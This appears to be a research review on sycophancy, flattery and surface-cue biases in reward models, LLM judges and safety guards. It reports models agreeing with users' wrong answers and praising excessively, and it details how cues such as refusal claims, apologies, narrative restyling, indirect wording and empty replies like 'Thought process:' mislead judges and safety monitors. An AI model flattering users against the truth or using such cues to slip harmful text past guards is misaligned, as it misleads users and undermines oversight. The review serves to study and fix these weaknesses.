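Some of these results may reflect guessing rather than bias, because a reward model can pick the correct option by luck and the filter keeps those questions. This matters most for the DeBERTa model. In a separate test it picked a correct mathematics solution over an incorrect one only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance level. Its agreement rate is also nearly the same for right and wrong suggestions. Much of its 63% may therefore reflect a lack of knowledge, and the other four models provide better evidence of a bias.

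The rates also vary by subject. The Skywork model built on Llama agreed with the user's error on 12% of general-knowledge questions but 51% of mathematics questions, and AllenAI's model did so on 27% and 76%. Perhaps a bare numerical answer is harder for the models to check than a familiar fact, so the user's suggestion has more influence. On mathematics questions that AllenAI's model had got wrong alone, though, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 96% of the time. If its users were usually right, agreeing with them could raise the model's overall accuracy.

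Reward models might also score agreeable replies higher because those replies repeat an answer from the user's message. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* treats word overlap between the prompt and the reply as a possible bias in its own right. A control prompt could mention the wrong answer without endorsing it, for example, "My friend said 72, but I have no idea." If the reward model still favored 72, repetition would be part of the cause.

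A comparison of three of the five models suggests that the bias depends more on reward training than on the base model, although three models are too few to support a general rule. AllenAI's model and one of the Skywork models with 8 billion parameters are both built on Llama 3.1 8B, but their rates of agreement with errors are 58% and 31%. The other Skywork model of that size had the same training on a different base, and its rate is 24%.

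### Hedging and the difference between confidence and warmth

The last column of the table concerns another bias, in how reward models score hedged answers. Fein and colleagues compared a direct answer, "The answer is 72", with a hedged one, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 72." They argue that a competent reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and last a direct wrong answer.

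The reward models often did not follow this order. When the researchers hedged the correct answer and left the wrong one direct, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. When both answers were wrong, the models usually preferred the direct one. On mathematics questions, the Llama-based Skywork model chose the hedged one less than 1% of the time. On general-knowledge questions, however, AllenAI's model preferred the hedged one 63% of the time.

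The researchers also attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to the correct reply and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model would favor high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on those it can't. The models' preference for confident labels correlated only weakly with their own correctness, with correlations ranging from about zero to 0.35.

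Penalizing hedging is different from favoring pleasing text, because a reply can be confident without being warm ("The answer is 72") or warm without being confident ("I may be wrong, but I'd love to help you work it out"). A reward model that penalizes hedging could therefore score some kind or modest replies lower. It might also penalize safety-signalling text, which often expresses doubt or tells the user to consult someone else.

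The two biases also do not increase together across the five models. The DeBERTa model agreed with wrong suggestions most often and had the smallest hedging penalty, although it was close to chance and so had little accuracy to lose. Among the other four, the model that agreed with wrong suggestions most often also had the smallest hedging penalty. The biases also differ inside the models. Fein and colleagues could reduce the hedging penalty by removing one direction from a model's internal state, but the same kind of edit for sycophancy tended to reduce useful agreement as well.

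Self-praise is closer to confidence than to warmth, because a reply that calls itself accurate expresses certainty. Reward models that score hedged text lower may well score self-praise higher. The confidence labels come close to testing this, but they are short labels rather than sentences in which a reply praises its own quality.

### Whether preference data teach agreement

A reward model learns from its labels, so a taste for agreement could start there. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward model in which such a taste is visible. They began with the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long document on how the models should behave, and turned it into 329 rubric items. The experiments used 89 of these. A language model scored each reply on every item, and the reward was a weighted sum:

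reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

The team set the weights by having a language model rank candidate replies under the constitution's guidance, then fitting the sum to those rankings. One of the items was sycophancy. Because a reply can agree with the user without being sycophantic, the grader compared each reply with new replies to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance changed, the original reply counted as more sycophantic.

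The team repeated this with three models. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3, close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Gemma 3's positive weight means that, of two replies with the same scores on everything else, the more sycophantic one would receive the higher reward, even though the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy.

Gemma 3's positive weight on sycophancy might reflect some good quality that often accompanies agreement and that no rubric item captures, rather than sycophancy itself. Each model also scored the rubric items itself, so scoring errors could affect the weights. Still, the difference in sign between the three models shows that the same written principles can produce opposite incentives depending on which model applies them. The weights also don't match the inherited preference for words about relationships. Qwen-based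 reward models had the strongest such preference, yet Qwen3's weight on sycophancy was close to zero.

Human labels give a weaker signal than one might expect. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on two large collections of human preferences to find which features of a preference pair make the human choice easy to predict. They trained the same model on 25 overlapping subsets, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 of the models and new to the other five. They had language models label every reply for 84 features, including its emotions, politeness, length and support for the user's point of view.

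Sycophancy features contributed very little overall, while length and whether a reply did what the user asked mattered much more. In one collection, the pairs that the reward models predicted most reliably tended to involve long, neutral replies that fully complied with the request. The models were noticeably worse at predicting the human's choice on new pairs when only the chosen reply accepted the user's framing without question. A strong general preference for going along with users should have made those pairs easy to predict.

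This finding is compatible with the high agreement rates in Fein and colleagues' test. On every question in that test, the five reward models scored one reply that corrected a user's false claim and another that repeated it. Such pairs may be rare in the ordinary conversations that Verhoeven and colleagues studied. A bias can therefore explain little of a reward model's behavior on typical data and still determine which reply scores higher when truth and agreement conflict. The two teams also used different reward models, and the links that Verhoeven and colleagues report are correlations.

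Compliance is easy to confuse with sycophancy because both give users what they want. A reply that writes a requested poem is compliant, while a reply that affirms a user's false belief is sycophantic because it sacrifices accuracy to agree. Reward models that appear to favor agreeable text may partly be scoring replies higher for doing what the user asked.

### Praise when correctness stays the same

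No 2026 study appears to have tested whether praise alone raises a reward model's score when the reply's correctness stays the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs come closest, but their flattering replies can also contain agreement and a cheerful tone, as their exercise example shows.

Research on praise has mostly studied the models that write it. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15% from GPT-5.4 and 32% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Those rates don't explain the cause. A reward model may have encouraged the praise, or the chat models may have learned it by imitating polite examples.

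The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could add the same compliment to correct and incorrect replies, with a neutral sentence of equal length as the control. They could then compare any rise in score with the usual gap between correct and incorrect replies to see whether a compliment could make an incorrect reply score as high as a correct one.

The neutral sentence is an essential control because extra length affects reward models differently. When Fein and colleagues made correct mathematics solutions much longer, the DeBERTa model's accuracy rose from 50% to 84%, while the accuracy of AllenAI's model fell from 81% to 56%. Without the control, the same compliment might raise one model's score and lower the other's just by adding words, and the change would look like an effect of the praise.

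The choice of questions also matters. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 42% of its replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of those about chemistry. Moral questions usually lack the answer keys that make it easy to hold correctness fixed in chemistry, so experts would need to confirm that the two versions of a reply are equally sound.

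## Whether LLM judges score flattery, warmth and self-praise higher

Tests published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that LLM judges give higher scores to replies that side with the user but lower scores to answers with an emotional tone, even a cheerful one. At least one small judge model also scores an answer higher when it claims to have been carefully revised. The size of each effect depends heavily on how the researchers built the comparison.

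### The same pairs for reward models, judges and people

In a 2025 study, Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same matched pairs to reward models, LLM judges and people, so the three can be compared directly. They tested five features: sycophancy, length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", because a reply can only side with a user who has taken a position.

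The researchers had GPT-4o answer each question and then rewrite its answer to be more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring the user's language, without overdoing it. Following the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues, they then had it rewrite that version to remove the agreeable language, and compared the two rewrites. GPT-4o was also one of the judges, but it wrote both versions, so a preference for its own style can't explain why it would choose the agreeable one.

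The team recruited English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Three people voted on each pair of responses. They could declare a tie, and each gave a reason. The LLM judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team prompted them to pick the better response or declare a tie, and gave them no criteria. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters.

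The judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. With 100 pairs, a true rate of 50% could easily appear as 40% or 60% by chance, but is very unlikely to appear as 75%.

The 50% figure for human readers calls for caution because they agreed no more often than chance would predict. After the researchers set aside ties and three-way splits, 85 pairs remained. Agreement on these was 74.1%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as 2/3, so only about 22% of the votes were unanimous. Three people choosing between two replies by coin flip would be unanimous 25% of the time. Readers may simply have different tastes, in which case 50% is a fair summary. But if many of them chose carelessly, the figure could hide a preference that more attentive readers would have shown.

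On the same text, the judges strongly favoured the agreeable version and the reward models did not, a contrast that holds regardless of how people voted. The method was also able to detect bias in reward models. With pairs made in the same way, they chose the longer reply 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the reply with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%.

This counts against the simplest version of a shared bias, in which any text that an LLM judge scores higher also gets a higher score from a reward model. Reward models may still be sycophantic in other ways. Fein and colleagues found that they often scored agreement with a user's wrong answer to a factual question higher, whereas these pairs differ mainly in how far they validate an opinion. A reward model could reward agreement with the user on a sum it can't verify without rewarding validation of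 the user's opinions.

The judges' 75–85% shows that they departed from human readers, but not necessarily that they made mistakes, because the opinion questions have no correct answers. The result also doesn't separate flattery from agreement. Every question was a single message, so the result doesn't cover cases where a user disputes a correct reply and the judge has to decide whether the model should have held firm.

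### When one reply is better than the other

A March 2026 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues produced a much smaller effect. It included two of the same models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Llama-based Skywork reward model, so the difference probably comes from the test.

Zhou and colleagues started with pairs of replies in which people had preferred one. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the rejected reply to agree with or flatter the user and removed such language from the preferred one. The benchmark measures each evaluator's flip rate, which is how often these edits change its choice. It has 295 pairs for sycophancy and 397 for sentiment (emotional tone).

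| Evaluator | Flip rate, sycophancy | Flip rate, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.2% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 11.9% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% | 22.3% |
| Four models fine-tuned as judges | 30.0–50.3% | 20.6–51.4% |
| Seven reward models | 10.5–20.5% | 4.7–14.9% |

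A modest bonus for agreement would reconcile the two studies. Suppose a judge adds half a point out of ten to any reply that sides with the user. That would decide between two replies that both deserve a 7, but it wouldn't change the verdict when one deserves an 8 and the other a 6. Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly used pairs of similar quality, while Zhou and colleagues mostly used pairs with a clear difference in quality. On this reading, sycophancy matters most when a judge compares replies of similar quality, as it often does when ranking two strong models or several attempts by one model.

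The low flip rates for strong judges may also be underestimates. After the rewriting, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair again and kept only those where its verdict still matched the original human preference. For sycophancy, this cut 500 pairs to 295. Some of the discarded pairs must have been faulty, because the rewrite had changed which reply was better. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the three judges that favored sycophantic replies in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, so the filter could have removed some of the pairs most likely to mislead a strong judge. The flip rates could also be too high, since they include verdicts that changed because of incidental edits.

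The benchmark also shows that judges are not always more vulnerable than reward models. The four strongest general-purpose judges had flip rates for sycophancy similar to those of the better reward models. The small, old and specially fine-tuned judges did much worse. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning a model to judge encourages it to rely on superficial patterns.

They also credit explicit reasoning for some of the strong judges' resistance. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same small Qwen3 models. The 4-billion-parameter judge gave consistent verdicts about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without it. The six cues tested included the order of the replies, their length and a claim that most people preferred one of them, but none involved tone or flattery. Reasoning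 may help less against agreement, which a judge can easily mistake for helpfulness.

### Cheerful, sad, angry and fearful answers

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of emotional tone, using six judges from 2024 and 500 mathematics and science questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each question, then rewrote one of the two in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone while keeping its content. Human reviewers confirmed that nearly all of the edits added the intended emotion and that 97% of the cheerful edits to better answers introduced no other bias.

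The table shows how often the judge's choice between the two answers changed. When the researchers ran the judges twice on unedited answers, the choice changed at most 3% of the time.

| Judge | Better answer made cheerful | Worse answer made cheerful | Better answer made angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.7% | 9.0% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.8% | 11.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 3.0% | 75.7% |
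| GLM-4 | 23.0% | 9.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 2.4% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 27.4% | 12.9% | 71.7% |

The judges did not favor cheerfulness. Adding it to the better answer made that answer lose between a fifth and two-fifths of the verdicts, and adding it to the worse answer rarely helped. The other three emotions hurt the better answer more, changing between 34% and 76% of verdicts.

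One of the paper's examples shows why the penalty for anger may be reasonable. The question was whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page running from "lever" to "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet first preferred a plain answer to a chatty one. After the plain answer became angry and ended with "Get it right!", the judge still called it more precise but said that the tone might put some users off, and it switched its verdict. (The plain answer also placed "laughter" after "litter" in the alphabet, which is wrong, and the judge missed this both times.)

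A penalty for cheerfulness is harder to justify, though an excited answer to an algebra problem may be slightly less clear than a plain one. Ye and colleagues used only factual questions, where cheerfulness adds nothing, so their result is weak evidence of how judges score messages of condolence or congratulation. Judges might well reward warmth in those. The result agrees with Lukassen and colleagues' later finding that an emotional tone counted against a reply.

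The sentiment figures in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark are also consistent with these results. Their test puts the emotion in the worse reply, as in the middle column of the table above, and the rates for their four strongest judges, 3.0–8.3%, fall within roughly the same range. This design can detect a judge that rewards emotion but not one that penalizes it, because the emotional reply was already losing.

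Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested newer judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with uses such as customer support for telephone companies in mind. The six judges scored answers one at a time from 1 to 10. For each of 50 questions, they scored a clean answer and eleven altered ones, each with a different cue, such as a positive, agreeable or empathic tone. Almost all of the altered answers scored lower on average than the clean ones. The drop was slight for wordiness (from 9.12 to 8.78 with GPT-4o) and large for factual errors (from 9.20 to 3.38 with GPT-5.1).

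This result is weaker evidence than it might seem that LLM judges don't score warmth higher. The researchers chose questions whose clean answers GPT-4o had already scored near the maximum, so a pleasant tone had little room to raise the score. GPT-4o's scores were also unstable. While preparing the data, the researchers kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o gave it at least 9, but in the main test it gave the answers with factual errors an average of 4.00.

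Agreement and cheerfulness seem to have opposite effects on judges, at least in these tests. This may be because validation responds to something the user said, so a judge with no criteria beyond "better" could count it as helpful, while cheerfulness in a science answer doesn't respond to anything. However, the two kinds of test also used different questions, so a proper comparison would add validation and cheerfulness to answers to the same questions.

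### Self-praise and the judge's internal state

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to testing self-praise. Seven judges scored the same answers to 4,500 questions with and without seven kinds of cue, on a scale of 1 to 10. One cue was a statement that the response "has been carefully revised and professionally refined".

That sentence raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by about 0.8 points on average, from a mean of 5.84. None of the study's other favorable cues raised scores nearly as much. The increase was smallest on school arithmetic, at 0.41 points, and largest on graduate-level science, at 1.15. A small judge can check simple sums more easily than advanced chemistry, so it may give more weight to how an answer is described when it can't verify the answer itself.

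Larger judges probably respond less to favorable cues. Five such cues, including the claim of revision, raised scores by an average of 0.24 points with Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.02 with GPT-4.1. Ye and colleagues also found no consistent effect when they showed their 2024 judges an answer's actual revision history, with score changes ranging from −5.5% to +2.2% depending on the judge. But a real history, unlike a bare claim of quality, lets the judge see the earlier faults.

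Zhou and colleagues tested a related cue, confidence, by making the worse reply more assertive. This overturned 5.9–11.6% of the correct verdicts by their four strongest judges, but 68.4% of those by Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for judging. Confident wording seems to affect weak judges most.

Praise from other people could lower a judge's scores in Xu and colleagues' study. A note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful lowered the scores Llama-3.1-8B gave by almost half a point on average, while a note that most reviewers found it unhelpful lowered them by about 1.6 points. Across all seven judges, unfavorable cues reduced scores much more than favorable ones raised them.

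Sentiment, one of the seven cues, had a small effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The positive version raised the score by about 0.17 points, and the negative version lowered it by 0.07. The positive version appears to add a few neutral, scholarly terms to the answer rather than cheerful language, so the increase may reflect a more academic style. The study therefore can't establish how warmth affects judges' scores.

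The researchers also looked for these biases inside three of the judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. Xu and colleagues compared the hidden states for clean and altered versions of the same answer, using cases where the cue had clearly changed the score. The typical difference between the two gives a direction, v, for each kind of cue. They could then change a judge's hidden state, h, without editing the text:

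new h = h + α × v

Here α sets the strength of the change. With a positive α, the judge scored a clean answer as if the cue were present. With a negative α, it scored an altered answer almost as if the cue were absent. A random direction of the same length had less than about a tenth of the effect. These directions therefore help determine the score rather than merely correlating with the bias. The researchers acknowledge that judges might also reach biased scores in other ways.

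Steering a judge with one cue's direction in place of another's had an effect 2 to 2.5 times weaker than using the correct direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times stronger than using a random one. This suggests that a judge's internal responses to different superficial cues partly overlap. The steering experiments used three unfavorable cues, so they don't show whether flattery, agreement and cheerfulness share a direction.

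These directions also helped predict unfair scores. On three benchmarks not used to fit it, a simple detector based on the hidden state correctly identified the degraded judgment in 82% of comparisons with a sound one. A language model that read only the text managed about 63%. The effect of a cue evidently depends on the judge as well as the words, so it is risky to generalize about LLM judges from one model.

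However, a difference in hidden states doesn't prove bias. In a plot that included the scholarly rewrites, most of the altered answers lay far from the clean ones, whatever score they received. A judge's hidden states may therefore reflect a change in tone that barely affects its score.

### Credit for an empty answer

Judges can also make serious mistakes on replies that contain no pleasing text. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a reply, and asked whether the reply matched the reference. The replies contained no answer, so an ideal judge would reject all of them. Some were phrases that usually introduce an answer, such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space.

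On a set of questions from many subjects, the judges accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer at very different rates:

| Judge | Accepted "Thought process:" | Accepted a single colon |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 73.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 67.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 4.7% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Replies such as "Thought process:" or a single colon contain no flattery, agreement or feeling. "Thought process:" might suggest that careful reasoning follows, which would make it loosely similar to self-praise, but a colon contains no claim. Some judges approve replies too readily, even when they are given the correct answer.

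This makes the result a useful control for research on flattery. If a judge accepts a wrong answer after someone adds "What a wonderful question!" to the front, the compliment may have worked because it is pleasant, or because almost any opening phrase would have had the same effect. Researchers could find out by adding "Solution" to the same answer instead. If both openings raise acceptance equally, the judge has a general weakness for opening phrases, and warmth is not needed to explain the rise. A neutral sentence would be a similar control for answers that claim to have been carefully revised, which Xu and colleagues compared only with unaltered answers.

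Larger open models were not reliably more resistant. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" only 11.7% of the time, far less often than the 72-billion-parameter version. In Zhou and colleagues' sycophancy benchmark, by contrast, the small general-purpose judges were among the most vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues also found that asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help and could worsen the results. Removing the question from the prompt helped considerably. That works for a judge that only has to match a reply to a reference answer, but a judge of sycophancy needs the user's message to tell whether the reply is siding with the user.

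## Whether safety guards pass harmful text that sounds kind or responsible

Researchers have known since at least 2018, when Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues published *All You Need is "Love"*, that affectionate words could help hide hateful messages from automatic classifiers. In newer tests of the guards and LLM judges that check chatbots for safety, an added claim, such as a statement that the chatbot has refused, misleads evaluators more than a responsible tone does, and friendly or polite wording has little effect. However, the evidence on friendliness is limited, and none of it concerns praise.

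### Positive words in missed hate speech

Most of the evidence on positive words comes from content moderation, where websites use classifiers to find hateful posts. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Google subsidiary Jigsaw (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). The services missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful statements in a dataset of mostly implicit hate, which works through stereotypes and insinuation.

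The team then looked for reasons in a sample of 1,086 misses. They estimated how much each word contributed to a classifier's score using SHAP, which hides words and measures how the score changes. Two of the researchers used these estimates to assign each miss to a category. One category, positive terms, came from *Learning from the Worst*, in which Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had annotators write hateful statements that would fool a classifier. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues noted that classifiers often pass hateful statements phrased in affectionate terms.

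Hartmann and colleagues attribute about a tenth of the misses to positive terms. Their breakdown by service gives slightly lower figures, from 4% for Amazon to 9% for Google, and about 7% across the whole sample. Implicit hate was a much more common reason, at 19–28%.

These percentages depend on the coders' judgment. When both coded the same items, they agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For 19–30% of the misses, depending on the service, the coders were unsure or thought the statement wasn't hateful.

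It is also unclear whether the positive words caused misses because they were positive. The words that contributed most to the misses included "lucky", "brave" and "health", but also "between", "chapter" and "episode". Perhaps any ordinary word lowers the score a little, because hateful training examples contain more slurs and group names. The audit found that the services rely so heavily on group names that they often flagged harmless statements containing them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to replace each positive word with a neutral one, whereas SHAP only hides the word.

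### An apology and a friendly closing

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran a more controlled test on LLM judges prompted to assess safety, which can also serve as guards. They tested 11 judges from five model families on 2,303 pairs of replies to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit material and child sexual abuse.

In the first test, a judge compared a reply with a copy that had one addition, and had to pick the safer one or declare a tie. The addition didn't change how safe the reply was, so the correct answer was always a tie. The researchers reported the net preference, the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost. If the altered copy won 60% and lost 10%, the net preference would be +50 points. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order of the replies affects some judges' choices.

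| Judge | Apology added | Friendly closing added | Invented source added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −14 | −10 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | 0 | −4 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +2 | −7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −16 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +5 | −19 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | −1 | +2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | −17 | −4 |
| Mistral 8x7B | +40 | +2 | −9 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | 0 | −3 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | −2 |
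| Command R | −49 | −4 | −48 |

Nine of the 11 judges strongly favored the copy with the apology. Command R Plus nearly always recognized the tie, and the smaller Command R marked the apology down by 49 points. The friendly closing offer to help with something else moved eight judges by 5 points or less, and two of the other three marked it down.

Both additions are courteous, but only one worked. The friendly closing, the closest thing in the study to plain warmth, had a median effect of zero. If the judges generally favored pleasant text, it should have helped too.

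The added apology also stated that the chatbot could not respond to the request, so the judges may have reacted to the refusal and ignored the regret. Refusals are normally good evidence of safety, because a chatbot that declines a request usually writes nothing harmful afterwards. An offer of further help is much weaker evidence, since chatbots add one to all sorts of replies. If so, the judges relied on a useful clue without checking whether the rest of the reply fitted it. The study can't confirm this, because it didn't test an apology without a refusal or a refusal without an apology. The apology and the offer were also at opposite ends of the reply, which may explain part of the difference.

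The invented source is further evidence that sounding responsible isn't enough. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant included it because safe replies about misinformation often cite sources, so they expected judges to associate citations with safety. No judge favored it by more than 2 points, and several marked it down. The researchers leave open why. The judges may have detected that the source was fake, or the citation may have made a harmful claim look more convincing.

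The first test probably exaggerates the practical effect, because the two copies differed only in the added sentence. In the second test, the researchers used replies from two different chatbots, added the sentence to every reply from one of them, and measured how much its win rate changed. The apology changed it by between −8 and +15 points, depending on the judge, and the friendly closing by at most 2. A 15-point shift could still make the less safe chatbot look like the safer one.

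Neither test measures how often a guard would pass harmful text. The replies included both safe and harmful ones, and a judge that calls one reply safer than another might still call both unsafe. The judges also date from 2023 and 2024. But random variation can't explain the result. GPT-4 Turbo, the least consistent judge, changed 5.7% of its votes when the researchers repeated a run, far too few to produce a preference of 97 points. Judges that agreed more with human raters were not reliably less affected by the apology. A carefully chosen panel of judges was still affected, though less than most single judges.

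### Responsible tone and responsible claims

*Style Over Substance*, a September 2026 audit by Zhou and colleagues (not the team behind the judge benchmark in the previous section), measures the errors more directly. The researchers collected 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, added fixed text before or after each one, and counted how many correct verdicts changed. The eight judges included two purpose-built guards, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, as well as general chat models and a simple keyword filter.

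The researchers divided the additions into two classes. Tone-only additions make no new claim about the reply. They include disclaimers, ethical remarks, moralizing conclusions and padding that looks like careful reasoning. Claim-adding text contains a claim that a reader could dispute, such as that the reply is a refusal or that it serves a legitimate purpose.

Adding text that changed only the tone altered 2.1% of correct verdicts by GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% by Llama Guard 4, the two most vulnerable judges. Adding text that made claims altered about three times as many, 6.2% and 5.3%. When these two judges were given identical text again, their verdicts changed on 0.5% and 0.3% of items. Whatever the researchers added, the verdicts of the guard gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed no more than they did by chance, so guards don't have to have this weakness.

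The averages understate the risk for harmful replies because they also include additions meant to make a refusal sound dangerous, which rarely changed either vulnerable judge's verdicts. On harmful replies alone, text that added claims changed about 10% of correct verdicts by each of these judges, while text that altered only the tone changed 2–2.5%.

Some responsible-sounding text made judges stricter. When a moralizing conclusion was added, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 harmful replies that it had previously missed, and it missed none that it had previously caught. The moralizing may have made it more obvious that the reply contained something harmful. If the guard simply associated ethical language with safety, it would have missed more harmful replies.

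The results for the apology, which also contained a claim to have refused, fit the distinction between tone and claims. Zhou and colleagues deliberately separate the two because a critic could argue that a claim changes the message, since someone who writes that they won't help and then helps contradicts themselves. But the harmful content is still there in full, so a guard that calls the whole message safe is wrong either way. The weakness may depend on instructions as well as training, since GPT-4o-mini made far fewer of these errors with a grading prompt that included an instruction to ignore tone.

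*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tests how guards respond to harmful replies that claim to be refusals. Five of the guards label both whether a reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The researchers added three different refusal remarks, one at a time, to the start of otherwise unchanged harmful replies. For the most affected guard, at least one remark changed the refusal label from "complied" to "refused" in 52% of cases. The figure was 30% for another guard and 13–17% for the rest.

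Those percentages measure how often the guards mislabeled compliance as refusal, not how often they labeled the reply harmless. But a remark that changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless was more likely than usual to have changed the refusal label too. The link was only partial, so a remark about refusing can apparently affect the harm verdict even when the guard still correctly labels the reply as compliance.

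### Style and politeness

A change in style unrelated to kindness or responsibility can also make guards miss harmful text. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as formal news and as literary narrative. A human annotator who had not seen the original labels gave the rewritten replies the same labels in at least 99% of cases, so the content was about as harmful as before.

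The bullet points made almost no difference to four safety classifiers, but the narrative style made three of them miss more harmful replies. The share missed rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench safety benchmark's own classifier, from 50% to 70% for Google's ShieldGemma, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. For Llama Guard 3, it went from 4% to 2%. The set had only 50 harmful replies, so the largest change amounts to 12 replies.

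The same three classifiers also flagged fewer of the safe replies when those replies were in narrative form. So the style seems to have made the classifiers more lenient in general, as a higher threshold for calling a text unsafe would. Similarly, if a guard passes more harmful replies after a model rewrites them warmly, the cause could be the warmth or just the unfamiliar style. Separating the two would require a comparison with rewrites in a neutral but equally unusual style.

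*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) comes closest to testing politeness. It mainly studies how translating an instruction into another language affects guards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. As a control, the researchers also reworded the instructions in English, with typos, a human paraphrase and four styles written by a language model, one of which was polite and wordy.

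Rewording in English had little effect on the guards' verdicts. For general-purpose guards, it raised the rate of changed verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points over a placebo comparison, and no guard caught a smaller share of harmful instructions when they were written in the polite style. Two guards built for agents were somewhat more sensitive to paraphrase, at 3.5 and 1.8 points, though translation affected them two to three times as much.

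The polite style changed the false alarm rate on harmless instructions, but the direction depended on the guard. The rate fell by 4.8 points for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, a small Nvidia model, and rose by 3.0 points for Qwen 3.5 9B. If all guards treated courtesy as a sign of safety, both rates should have fallen. The polite style also added length, so either politeness or length could have caused these shifts.

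### How bluntly a request is worded

Guards respond much more strongly to bluntness. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks. The indirect version implied its aim, the direct version stated it plainly, and the blunt version spelled it out without softening. Two language models checked that the intent stayed the same, and two people confirmed this on a sample, although they had some trouble telling direct from blunt.

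Karne set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests, then kept the threshold fixed. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each guard flagged.

| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The differences within rows show that the guards responded to wording as well as intent. Llama Guard 3 flagged blunt requests about six times as often as indirect ones. The OpenAI guard's flag rate varied the least of the four, but it missed about a quarter of the blunt requests, which the other three almost always caught.

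Karne tested whether indirect requests are milder, which would justify guards in flagging them less often, and found that they still led to harmful answers. The chat model Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. In total, it refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one, and for 86% of these, two automatic graders agreed that at least one of its answers was harmful. The guards were also weakest on the requests that the chat model answered.

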